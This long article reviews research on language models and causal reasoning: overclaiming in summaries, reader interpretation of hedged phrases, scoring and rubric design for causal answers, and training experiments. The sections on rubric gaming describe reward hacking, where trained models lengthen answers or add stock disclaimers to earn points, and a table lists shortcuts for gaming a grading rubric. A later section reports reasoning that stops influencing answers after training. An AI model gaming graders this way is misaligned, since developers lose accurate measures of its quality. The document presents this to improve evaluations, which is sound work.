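None of these figures measures how often models overclaim causation. In one abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which turns an association into an effect, but Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated", which adds no causal claim. They count that as a broader conclusion too, in this case because it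 drops the limits on whom the finding applies to. They recommend that developers make models report results in the past tense. That would fix DeepSeek's sentence but not ChatGPT-4o's, because "lowered the risk" is just as causal as "lowers the risk".

Summaries can also repeat the way authors present their results. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) tested 22 models on medical abstracts with "spin", meaning wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are. Spin swayed the models more easily than human experts, and the models repeated it in their plain-language summaries. However, they could generally recognize spin, and suitable prompts reduced its influence. This research concerns trials, but Claude's headlines in the Carro experiment also followed the causal wording of the abstracts. A user who wants an independent judgement of a study would do well to paste in its methods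 and results, not just the abstract.

### What readers make of "linked to" and "associated with"

Researchers who study news coverage have drawn fine distinctions between causal phrases. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, used a seven-point scale. For a claim about wine and cancer, its top five steps are, from weakest to strongest, "associated with", "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and "increases".

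*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, a later replication, reports a 2017 finding by Adams and others that ordinary readers did not consistently tell "associated with", "linked to" and "might increase" apart. Later work by the same group therefore classes these three phrases as cautious claims, and "can increase" and "increases" as strong ones. Readers do notice the difference between "linked to" and "causes", but many will miss the difference between "linked to" and "may cause", so an assistant gains little by deliberating over those two.

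Readers can draw a causal conclusion from a phrase even when they recognize it as weaker. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, report three studies of how people interpret the most careful of these phrases. Participants took "X is associated with Y" to mean that Y causes X, but they took the statement that X is associated with an increased *risk* of Y to mean that X causes Y. The word order and the mention of risk suggested a causal direction that neither sentence states.

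If this carries over to business data, the manager would take "feature use is associated with a lower risk of leaving" to mean that the feature keeps customers. "Feature use is associated with loyalty" describes the same table just as accurately, but the manager might take it to mean that loyal customers try the feature.

An explanation can have a similar effect. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* argues that explaining why a result might occur makes it seem more real, so authors who discuss possible mechanisms may lead readers to a causal conclusion without stating one. Language models readily supply such explanations. A reply that users "may stay because the feature becomes part of their daily routine" is hedged, but it tells the manager how the feature could keep users without mentioning how firm size could account for the same result.

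Careful verbs are therefore not enough, and it seems better to give the competing explanation in the same sentence, as in "users leave less often, mostly because more of them are large firms". This advice is an inference from the experiments, which tested how readers react to the phrases themselves but not how they react to a competing explanation.

### A randomized trial of caveats

Writers often leave out caveats because they expect them to bore people. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested that assumption in a trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For some releases, chosen at random, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, using "may" or "linked to" for observational findings and "increases" for experiments. For others, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could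 establish cause and effect. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant synonym change. The researchers then examined 2,257 resulting news stories.

| Outcome | With the suggestion | Without it | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Main news claims that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 0.7 to 1.6 |
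| News stories with a statement about causality | 15% | 10% | 0.9 to 2.6 |
| Releases that got coverage, for matched claims | 55% | 55% | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Releases that got coverage, for added statements | 53% | 56% | 0.8 to 1.0 |

Only the effect on headlines was statistically significant, and it was small. This was partly because the groups ended up with similar releases. Press offices accepted about 60% of the suggestions, and many releases in the control group were already cautious. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* suggests that the profession had been growing more cautious anyway.

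Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by their final content. Headlines matched the evidence for 60% of the stories when the release matched it too, and for 32% when it didn't. A statement about causality appeared in 20% of the stories when the release had one and in none when it didn't. Releases with such a statement also got more coverage (66% against 52%). But press offices chose which caveats to keep, and may have kept them more often for important studies, for example, so this difference doesn't show that caveats attract journalists. Adams and colleagues make the same point about this analysis, which is correlational even though it comes from a randomized trial.

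The randomized comparison found no evidence that cautious claims reduce coverage, although its interval includes a moderate loss or gain. For the added statements, the interval runs from no loss to a loss of about five percentage points, which seems a small sacrifice for a more accurate story. It is more worrying that four out of five stories left out the caveat even when the release included one.

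The same could happen to an assistant's reply if the manager forwards its main point to the board. A caution in a separate final sentence is easy to cut, while "probably doesn't reduce departures by much" includes the caution in the claim.

### From press releases to chat

The trial measured whether journalists covered a study, not whether readers lost interest in the article. A chatbot user differs from both groups. The manager asked the question, reads the reply directly, and can ask what a caveat means. Caveats may therefore be more acceptable than in the news, or less acceptable if the manager wanted a yes or no.

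Length is probably a drawback. When Ceraolo and colleagues rated GPT-4o's answers to 50 causal questions from 1 to 5, the answers averaged 3.83 for effectiveness but only 2.88 for efficiency, because they were often too wordy. These are a few researchers' ratings of an old model, and we can't tell from them how much of the wordiness came from caveats. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during a model's training prefer confident ones to hedged ones, but they didn't test this.

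An experiment on causal answers in chat could show each participating manager one of the three earlier replies, chosen at random: the one that overclaims, the one that over-hedges or the one that gives the adjusted gap. The managers would then estimate how many departures the feature prevents and decide whether to pay for the reminder or the training program. Another group of managers would get replies about the company's lottery, where the feature does reduce departures by about four points.

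The lottery replies matter because a caveat that lowers trust is useful only when the claim deserves less trust. If caveats made managers doubt the lottery result as much as the original table, their average trust would fall but their decisions would not improve. The experiment should therefore score managers' estimates and decisions as well as ask how much they trust the assistant. It could also ask them to write a one-sentence summary for a colleague, to see which caveats they repeat.

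## Grading studies: how to score a causal answer

Repeating an experiment with managers for every new model would take too long, so researchers usually score the models' replies directly. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of a model's verdicts that match the answer key.

### Accuracy depends on the mix of cases

A model that rejects every claim is 90% accurate on a test with nine unsound claims for every sound one. It would be 100% accurate on the 1,360 intervention cases from Geng and colleagues, where the right answer is always no.

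Accuracy equals the share of claims that are sound times the rate at which the model accepts them, plus the share that are unsound times the rate at which it rejects them. Changing the mix of sound and unsound claims can therefore reverse a ranking of models by accuracy. The table compares a model that rejects every claim, Claude Haiku 3.5, which accepted 40% of sound claims and rejected 96% of unsound ones, and an invented model that accepts 90% of sound claims and rejects 80% of unsound ones.

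| Mix of claims | Rejects everything | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine unsound for each sound | 90% | 90.4% | 81% |
| Equal numbers | 50% | 68% | 85% |
| Nine sound for each unsound | 10% | 45.6% | 89% |

Haiku ranks first in the top row, but it barely beats a model that rejects every claim without reading the question. Reporting the acceptance rate for sound claims separately from the rejection rate for unsound ones avoids this problem, because neither rate depends on the mix of sound and unsound claims. The model that rejects everything would have an acceptance rate of 0%, as long as the test includes some sound claims.

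Both rates still depend on how hard the cases are. GPT-4 Turbo rejected all 50 unsound claims in Chang's simplest cases, but only 87.5% of the 1,360.

A user also needs to know how often a claim is sound when the model endorses it, which again depends on the mix of sound and unsound claims. If a tenth of users' claims are sound, then out of every 100 claims the invented model endorses 9 sound ones and 18 unsound ones, so two thirds of its endorsements are wrong. If half are sound, only 18% of its endorsements are wrong. Nobody knows the mix in real conversations, so a tester should report how often the model endorses sound claims and how often it endorses unsound ones, and let readers calculate the share of wrong endorsements for several mixes.

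### When abstaining pays

A model can also decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, it can expect *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering. That is more than 0 only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

With no penalty for wrong answers (*c* = 0), as in ordinary accuracy, the model should always guess. With *c* = 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with *c* = 3, only if it is more than 75% sure. A model that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points with *c* = 1 and 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 with *c* = 3. On a yes-or-no question, abstaining is never better than answering with *c* = 1, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

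In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They argued against grading by accuracy again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026).

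The penalty can reflect what a mistake would cost. The manager's training program would gain $20,000 if the feature works and lose $50,000 if it doesn't, so *c* is 2.5, which gives the same 71% threshold as before. Kalai and colleagues consider tailored penalties impractical for a general test, because the harm from a mistake varies with the user and the problem.

Scoring abstentions as 0 can reward a model for never answering. With *c* = 3, a model that answers every question and gets 70% right averages −0.2 points, so it ranks below a model that always abstains. That is a bad result if the questions were about the company's lottery, where the data do support an answer.

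The remedy is to deduct *a* points for abstaining on a question that the data can answer. Answering then gives a higher expected score than abstaining if *p* > (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 3 and *a* = 1, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%, and the score of the model that never answers drops to −1. With *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 62.5%, which leaves some room to abstain when unsure.

A grader must also distinguish "these data can't settle the question" from "I'd rather not say". The first is a claim about the evidence and can be right or wrong. The grading prompt in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) puts the two in separate categories. If the manager's data can't settle a question, saying so is correct and should earn full marks.

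### Marking by fixed rules

To deduct points for needless abstention, a tester has to know which questions the data can answer. Simulated data make this possible. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) generate a causal model, write a story around it and produce a data table, keeping the true answers private. Standard algorithms determine whether each effect is identified. If it isn't, the correct answer is to abstain, and abstaining on an answerable question counts as a failure. Fixed formulas score every answer, so the same answer always gets the same mark.

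Each model took an exam of 100 tasks three times. GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the pass-or-fail tasks on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 came next with 81%. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 69%, partly because its provider's safety filters blocked some of its work and a missing answer to a pass-or-fail task counts as a failure.

The pass rate combines tasks where the model should abstain with tasks where it should answer, so it has the same weakness as accuracy. The number of tasks scored pass-or-fail does give some indication of how often a model abstains needlessly. Normally 34 tasks are scored this way and the other 66, such as estimates, get a graded score. If a model wrongly abstains on one of those 66, the task moves to the pass-or-fail group and counts as a failure. For the eleven top-ranked models, that group never grew beyond 38 tasks, so they seldom abstained needlessly on the 66, at least when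 the instructions explicitly offered abstaining as an option.

Fixed rules can score a number or a verdict, but a reader has to judge whether a reply to the manager explains the problem clearly.

### Marking by rubric

A rubric lists what a good reply should contain and how many points each item is worth. A language model usually marks the replies, because paying experts to read thousands of them is expensive.

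Du and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-4o, against three doctoral students in statistics on 150 replies. GPT-4o's mark differed from the students' average mark by 11% of the full mark on average, which Du and colleagues call close agreement.

With the data in the prompt, the ten models averaged only 23%, so the typical grading error was about half the typical score. The gap varied by subject, from 5 points for interventions to 17 for mediators.

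On counterfactual questions, the gap between GPT-4o's marks and the students' was 15 points. Every model averaged below 19% on these questions, and the average across models was about 10%. A grader that gave every reply zero would differ from the students by exactly their average mark. If that mark was also about 10%, the zero grader would have been closer to the students than GPT-4o was.

Random grading errors largely cancel when a tester averages over many replies, so o4-mini's 26-point lead over Mistral 7B is probably safe. Consistent errors, such as a preference for long replies, remain after averaging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash finished within two points of one another, so a slight preference for one model's style could change their order. Du and colleagues don't report the direction of the errors or how much the students differed among themselves, so we can't tell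 whether another statistician would have come closer than GPT-4o.

### How HealthBench treats uncertainty

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and some of them also judged whether replies met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgements and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

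The model grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Its macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to criteria that replies met and criteria they missed, was 0.709. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

Physicians also labelled part of the collection by the kind of uncertainty in each question. Some questions have *reducible* uncertainty, such as missing context that the user could supply. Others have only *irreducible* uncertainty, where medical knowledge is unsettled, and some have none. Graders can use these labels to reward a clarifying question in the first group, a plain statement of doubt in the second and a direct answer in the third.

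The distinction applies well to causal questions. The manager can look up when each firm started using the feature, but not how enthusiastic its administrator was. A reply should ask for the dates and state its uncertainty about the administrators' enthusiasm.

Physicians also disagreed more about questions with reducible uncertainty, which missing context could resolve. Their odds of disagreeing were 2.55 times as high as for questions with no uncertainty, whereas irreducible uncertainty made no difference. But reducible uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing context would leave most disagreements unresolved. For causal tests, it still seems wise to tell graders what the user could have supplied if asked.

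### An audit of published studies

A model can also grade researchers' studies. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) presents ARGUS, a system that checks difference-in-differences studies on eleven points, such as whether the groups were on parallel trends and whether another policy started at the same time. For each point, ARGUS searches the paper for relevant passages, and a model then rates the risk of a problem as low, medium or high. If the search finds nothing relevant, ARGUS gives no rating for that point.

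Zhang and colleagues tested ARGUS by planting one flaw at a time in a short invented study. ARGUS found 8 of 11 flaws (73%), and a keyword-search program found 2 (18%). In an earlier version of the test, detection was perfect because the planted text contained the phrases the detector searched for. Including the word "confounder" in a scenario can inflate scores in a test of assistants in the same way.

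A high detection rate, like a high rejection rate, means little on its own. In a larger version of the test, Claude Opus 4.8 was the rater and caught every flaw that Zhang and colleagues had written into the text. But in 18 of those 22 comparisons, it also flagged the same point in the sound version.

ARGUS abstained on about 40% of its assessments of 26 real economics papers. For five of the papers, two people outside the research team rated the same 55 points and settled their differences. ARGUS rated 33 of these points, and it was harsher than the human ratings on 25 and never more lenient. It abstained on the other 22, although both people had found relevant evidence in the paper for 19 of them.

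Much of the harshness came from concluding that a paper lacked the evidence after finding only a weakly relevant passage. An assistant makes the same mistake if it reads only the abstract and criticizes the study for ignoring income, when the methods section describes adjusting for it.

A simple correction, which lowered "high" to "medium" when the search had gone badly, raised exact agreement with the human ratings from 8 of 33 to 25 of 33. But answering "medium" every time would have matched 26. Agreement adjusted for chance rose only from 0.08 to 0.23, and its confidence interval included zero. Zhang and colleagues had also devised the correction on the same five papers they used to test it.

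ARGUS is intended as an aid to expert reviewers, which seems the right use for it for now. None of the 26 papers evaluates a climate policy in the narrow sense, so we don't yet know how well ARGUS performs on the kind of study named in its title.

### A rubric for the manager's question

The following rubric assigns points based on the earlier working standard, with one answer key for the manager's original table and another for the company's lottery.

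| Item | Points | Original table | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 3 | The feature probably has little effect | The feature reduces departures |
| Size | 2 | One point among firms of the same size (1), give or take two (1) | Four points (1), with an interval of 2.5 to 5.5 (1) |
| Reason | 2 | Large firms use the feature more and seldom leave | The company assigned the feature at random |
| Direction | 1 | The mix of firms exaggerates the benefit | Not scored |
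| Next step | 2 | Dates of first use, or a randomized trial (1), and how the result could change the answer (1) | Not scored |

The maximum is 10 points for the original table and 7 for the lottery. Four further rules apply.

- A wrong verdict loses 6 points.
- A reply without a verdict loses 1 point, since the data support one in both cases.
- A generic caveat, such as "correlation isn't causation", earns nothing.
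- A reply may list two threats that it doesn't connect to the facts of the case. Each further one loses 1 point, as does any false statement. For the lottery, a warning about confounding counts as a false statement.

If we count only the score for the verdict, a model should commit itself when 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > −1, that is, when it is more than about 56% sure. Here is a cautious reply to the question about the original table.

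> Correlation isn't causation. Confounding, selection bias, reverse causation or measurement error could explain the difference, so treat it with caution.

And here is a more useful one.

> The feature probably doesn't have much effect. Large firms seldom leave and use the feature more, which accounts for about ten of the eleven points. Do you know when each firm started using it?

| Item | Cautious reply | Useful reply |
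|---|---|---|
| Verdict | −1 | 3 |
| Size | 0 | 1 |
| Reason | 0 | 2 |
| Direction | 0 | 1 |
| Next step | 0 | 1 |
| Surplus threats | −2 | 0 |
| Total | −3 | 8 |

The useful reply loses one point for omitting the margin of error and another for not explaining why the dates matter. Its point for direction is debatable because it only implies that the benefit looks too large. The phrase "accounts for about ten of the eleven points" is hard to read any other way, but a strict grader might disagree.

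The weights are a matter of judgement, and no study has tested them. Before using the rubric, a tester should have two people mark the same sample of replies, then publish how often they differ on each item.

### Matched pairs

Even with a good rubric, a model can score well because of a habit that happens to suit the test cases. Pairs of questions that differ in one respect can reveal such habits.

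In one kind of pair, the two versions differ only in how the treatment was assigned. Both could report that 15% of customers with a feature left, compared with 19% of those without it. One version adds, "We chose who got the feature by lottery," and the other adds, "Customers chose whether to switch the feature on." Only the first supports a causal claim, and a model should get credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always accepts the claim or always rejects it then scores 0%, and one that tosses a coin for each answer scores 25% on average.

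In another kind of test, the data stay the same and the labels change, as in the drink-label experiment. The two answers should match, but a model that ignores the data will also give matching answers, so the tester needs a third version with the original label and different data. Leban and colleagues ran this kind of test, changing only the story and the variable names, and found that scores were stable.

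Pairs can also settle disputes about wording, such as the one over the word "assignment" in the IHDP question.

Each version needs several runs, because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. In the CausalDS exam, the model Kimi K3 passed 82% of the pass-or-fail tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 53% in all three. A tester who ran each version once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the label.

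### How a model could game the rubric

Developers also use rubrics to train models, and a model trained on a rubric may learn to score higher without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with a fairly reliable grader. Three stronger models then compared its replies with those of the original model. They chose the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but chose the original on 78% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's replies were more complete than the original's, but also longer and less accurate.

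A likely reason is that about 90% of the points were for including something, and few were for avoiding errors. In HealthBench, 76% of the points are for including something. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an item that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding the same disclaimer to every reply. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the judges were language models.

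Each item in the manager's rubric offers its own shortcut.

| Item | Shortcut | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Always say "probably little effect" | Include the lottery and other sound claims |
| Size | Quote every figure in the table | Credit only the figure the reply presents as its best estimate |
| Reason | List every known bias | Require a fact from the case, and deduct for surplus threats |
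| Direction | Say the bias "could go either way" | Give credit only for a direction, or for a specific reason why it is unclear |
| Next step | Always recommend a randomized trial | Require what it would compare and how the result could change the answer |

The countermeasures can fail too. A model could attach a fact to every bias, for example by writing "small firms may have misreported their use", and only a grader who knows the case can tell that this is unlikely to matter. The deduction for extra threats could also discourage a model from mentioning a real third threat, so the rubric exempts threats that the reply connects to the facts.

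Weak graders are easier to game. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader during medical training, the share of newly earned credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the wrong credits went to replies that met only part of a multi-part item. The manager's rubric therefore awards separate points for the estimate and its margin of error.

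Another safeguard is to look for ways to exploit the rubric before using it. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) asked a model to write answers that satisfied a rubric but were otherwise poor. A tester could do the same here, then add an item or a deduction for any flaws the rubric missed. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another method, which drops some items at random at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing.

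## Training experiments: what teaching causal reasoning changes

Developers could use a rubric like the manager's as a reward in training. The published experiments mostly use exercises with answers that a computer can calculate instead, because these are easy to mark exactly.

### Exercises with computable answers

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 questions about systems of two to six variables. In a three-variable question, a model might have to decide whether A directly causes C, given that A and C are correlated, B and C are correlated, and A and B are independent.

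Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and there are no other variables. If C caused both A and B, or were a link in a chain between them, A and B would be correlated. So A and B must both cause C, which makes C a collider.

If A and B were instead correlated overall but independent among cases with the same value of C, C could be either a mediator or a common cause. The claim that A causes C would no longer be valid, because a claim is valid in Corr2Cause only if it holds in every structure that fits the statements.

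Each question includes a sentence stating that the system is closed, with no hidden variables. Without it, even the first question would have no definite answer, because a hidden trait could affect both A and C.

The other well-known set is CLadder, also from 2023. A program writes its yes-or-no questions, which cover all three of Pearl's levels, and computes the answers. Here is an invented question in its style, with the manager's figures.

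> Firm size affects feature use and leaving, and feature use affects leaving. Nothing else connects them. Among large firms, 6% of non-users and 5% of users leave. Among small firms, 25% of non-users and 24% of users leave. Large firms make up 30% of all firms. Would using the feature make a firm more likely to leave?

As before, the adjustment formula gives a departure rate of 18.3% with the feature and 19.3% without it, so the answer is no.

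### Scores on Corr2Cause

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, and none did well. GPT-4's F1 score, here on a scale of 0 to 100, was 29.1. Only about 15% of the claims in the test are valid, so a model that called every claim valid would score 26.4. (One version of GPT-3 did exactly that.)

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, seemed to solve the problem. Jin and colleagues then changed the test questions without changing their logic, either by rewording the causal claims or by renaming the variables in reverse alphabetical order, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

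| Fine-tuned model | Original questions | Reworded claims | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |

A model that had learned the rules of inference would give the same answers whatever the variables were called, but GPT-2 Large scored barely higher than it would have by labeling every claim valid.

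By 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better without fine-tuning on the task. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports an F1 score of 66.3 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 64.6 for DeepSeek-R1. Splitting the task into four prompts raised the scores to 83.8 and 79.8. With the four prompts, 91% of the claims o3-mini accepted were valid, and it accepted 78% of all valid claims.

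Some of that improvement probably comes from the prompts, which listed the steps of a standard algorithm for working out causal structure from correlations, so the models only had to follow them. Both models are well out of date, and current ones probably score higher. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed nearly all the pass-or-fail tasks in the newer CausalDS exam.

### Shortcuts in CLadder

Scores on CLadder have risen too, from 64% for GPT-4 in 2023 to over 90% for current reasoning models. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that the increase shows causal reasoning. They found that many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. The invented question has this flaw, because anyone who notices that 5% is less than 6% gets the right answer without using firm size.

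A random forest, a simple statistical classifier, reached 87% on average after training on surface features of the questions. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models that had probably never seen CLadder. These started between 52% and 64%, and all passed 94% after 16,000 examples. CLadder has been public for three years, so newer models may well have learned the same patterns from their training text.

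In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted the sentences that gave the background and causal structure, which made the questions formally unanswerable. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

That result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Without the first two sentences of the invented question, most readers would still guess that firm size is a confounder, because the remaining figures are the ones needed to adjust for it. A model could make the same guess and then reason correctly. CounterBench, a newer test with a similar design, provides stronger evidence. Clarke and colleagues report that models with high accuracy on CLadder did no better on CounterBench than random guessing.

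### Imitating answers or being rewarded for them

A developer can train a model on such exercises in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts, and training makes those that reached the right answer more likely.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, compared the two on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Each question described a system of ten yes-or-no variables, gave every link and probability, and asked for the probability of one variable. An answer counted as correct only if it was within one percentage point of the true value.

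In models with 7 billion parameters or more, reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning on questions about associations and interventions. It also carried over better when the researchers trained a model at one of Pearl's levels and tested it at another. But it did worse at every level in the smallest model, and on counterfactuals in models of every size. Adding an explanation of a suitable method for counterfactuals to the prompt made little difference.

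In the main comparison, the models trained by reinforcement wrote out their reasoning, while the supervised models gave only the answer, so the effect of the training method can't be separated from the effect of the reasoning. Writing out the reasoning matters a lot. On associations and interventions, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when it reasoned step by step without extra training than when it answered directly after supervised training. The results therefore don't show that models learn more from rewards than they would from worked examples.

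In this test, questions about associations were usually harder than questions about interventions, the reverse of what Pearl's levels might suggest. Interventions are normally harder because the data don't contain the necessary information, but here Lu and colleagues supplied all of it. A model could therefore predict the result of setting a variable by fixing its value and calculating forwards, whereas using an *observed* value also required reasoning backwards to the likely causes.

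Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, report a larger gain. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 questions about effects and counterfactuals. It scored 27% before training and 51% after a short warm-up on worked solutions. Further supervised training raised its score to 70%, while the best form of reinforcement learning raised it to 93.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4% on the same test.

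The trained model's lead over o3 may partly come from learning a convention in the answer key. In a sample question from Chen and colleagues, "appearance" is high in 43.6% of cases with low traffic congestion and 5.1% of cases with high congestion. The question is whether, in the cases with low congestion, high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. In plain English the answer is no, because the probability would have fallen, but the answer key has yes because its formula subtracts the two figures in the opposite order. A model trained on such questions can learn this convention, while o3 has to guess it. On this type of question, o3 scored 30% and the trained model 90%.

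The comparison between training methods is more reliable because all of them used the same questions. When the researchers deleted the line that named the type of effect to calculate, the supervised model's score fell by 31 points, while the scores of the models trained by reinforcement fell by about 3. Rewording the questions lowered the scores of both kinds of model by only 7 or 8 points, far less than the fine-tuned models of 2023 lost on Corr2Cause.

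### Simulators and axioms

Training questions need correct answers, which real data seldom provide. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) instead have a language model write small programs that simulate causal systems. They find out what an intervention would do by changing a value in the program and running it. The language model adds one variable at a time and checks the program after each addition, which fails less often than writing a large system all at once.

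In one experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters trained on systems of two variables, then four, six and eight. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so the model couldn't rely on medical or business knowledge. For each question, the model had to give the value of every variable in the system, which made it unlikely to guess the right answer. The tests used new systems with up to ten variables.

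| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, not trained on simulators | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, not trained on simulators | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The skill carried over to medical systems, but the gain was only about half as large. Qwen3-4B, a slightly larger model from the next generation, did better on the medical systems without this training than the trained model did. A developer who wants better causal calculation may therefore gain more from switching to a newer model than from training an old one this way, but could also do both.

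Astorga and colleagues found no sign that the gains were levelling off as they added training questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved about as much from simulators it had written itself as from those GPT-5 wrote, so a developer would not need to pay for a stronger model to write them.

Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, tried to teach the rules directly, using examples such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." They trained a tiny model, with 67 million parameters, from scratch on chains of three to six variables, and it could then answer questions about chains of up to fifteen. A model trained only on chains with every arrow pointing forwards failed on branching structures, but one also trained on chains with some arrows reversed could handle them.

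They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, on similar examples. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which variables are independent rose from 30% to 70%. If yes and no were about equally common, random guessing would score about 50%, so some of the gain may have come from correcting a bias towards one answer. On Corr2Cause, which was not used in training, its F1 score doubled to about 37. That was higher than GPT-4's score, but o3-mini later reached 66 with no special training.

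### When experimental data lose to observational data

In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested whether small models that read rows of numbers learn more about causes from experimental results than from observational records. In the 50 simulated worlds used for the main test, a hidden confounder made the correlation between X and Y negative, even though raising X raised Y. The models saw four records from a world and had to predict Y for several values of X set by intervention.

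How often the models got the direction right depended on the kind of record they had when they answered. Increasing the share of experimental data in training didn't improve their accuracy.

| Records shown | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observational, two experimental | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experimental | 41 | 5 | 4 |

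The top row is no surprise, since Xun had picked worlds where observational records mislead. The middle row is more worrying, because those models also had experimental records and still often followed the observational ones. Xun then deleted the observational records without retraining the model, and the model got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. Doubling the experimental records while keeping the observational ones didn't have this effect.

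These models have 26 million parameters and can't read prose. A version with nearly a billion parameters showed the same tendency, but assistants are far larger and may not share it. The manager can guard against it by asking about the lottery and the original table in separate conversations. If the assistant is less sure of the lottery result when it sees both together, the weaker evidence is probably interfering with the stronger.

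### Whether rewarding answers improves the reasoning

Reinforcement learning of this kind rewards the final answer, so the reasoning could improve, stay the same or stop influencing the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, using 40 kinds of puzzle, such as small sudokus and matrix rotations. They cut the model's reasoning short at various points and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer was fixed before the reasoning began, the reasoning had no influence on it.

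Training a model with 3 billion parameters generally raised its accuracy, but in 19 of the 40 tasks its answer depended less on its reasoning after training. In 17 tasks, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the written reasoning contributed little.

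Two remedies worked. One was to train the model on a few dozen worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. The other was to add a reward for reasoning that influenced the answer or that another model could follow. The added rewards improved the reasoning on both measures without lowering accuracy.

None of these puzzles is about causal inference, where the picture is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their larger models commit fewer errors of probability and causal logic, such as treating an intervention as an observation. Their smallest model, which seldom got the working right, stopped showing it and guessed. (Another language model identified the errors, and it agreed with a researcher in 25 of 30 checks.)

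Chang and Geng describe a further danger they call reward entrenchment. If a model treats a correlation as a causal effect and happens to be right, the reward strengthens the bad method. They prove that a reward based only on observed values of X and Y can't distinguish a real effect from a hidden common cause. The proof doesn't cover CauSim, whose answers come from simulated interventions, but a reward can still strengthen a shortcut when it gives the right answer.

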